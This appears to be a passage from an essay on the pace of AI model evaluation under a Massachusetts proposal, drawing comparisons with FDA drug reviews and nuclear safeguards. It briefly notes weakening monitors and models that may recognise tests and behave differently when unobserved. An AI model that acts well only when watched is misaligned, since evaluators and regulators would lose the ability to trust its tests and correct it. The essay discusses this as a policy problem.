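Massachusetts proposes an evaluation every four months. Anthropic released five leading models between April and November 2026, so each evaluation would have to cover two or three models. Evaluators could keep up if the same tests stayed valid, as the boiler test did through many changes of design. Saturated benchmarks and weakening monitors suggest that many AI tests will not stay valid.

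The models are also general-purpose. When the FDA reviewed old drugs, its expert panels could rate each claim on the label. An AI model has no comparable list of uses, and one that is safe for answering questions may be dangerous when a customer connects it to a bank's computers. Regulators will probably develop separate measures for separate hazards. Some could come quickly, such as a test of whether a model can break into a standard computer network, because the result is clear. A test of whether a model will behave well when nobody is checking has no such clear result, especially if the model can recognise the test.

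Other steps depend on people and events. There have been few serious AI accidents so far, so evaluators have little to check their predictions against. Courts need time to decide what counts as adequate evidence, and regulators need enough skilled staff who are independent of the developers. The FDA spent most of eight years on such work after 1962.

Better AI could speed up drafting and analysis, but it can't make governments agree. Even if AI had done all the technical work on nuclear safeguards instantly, inspectors would still have waited about 24 years for governments to give them the power to look for undeclared material.
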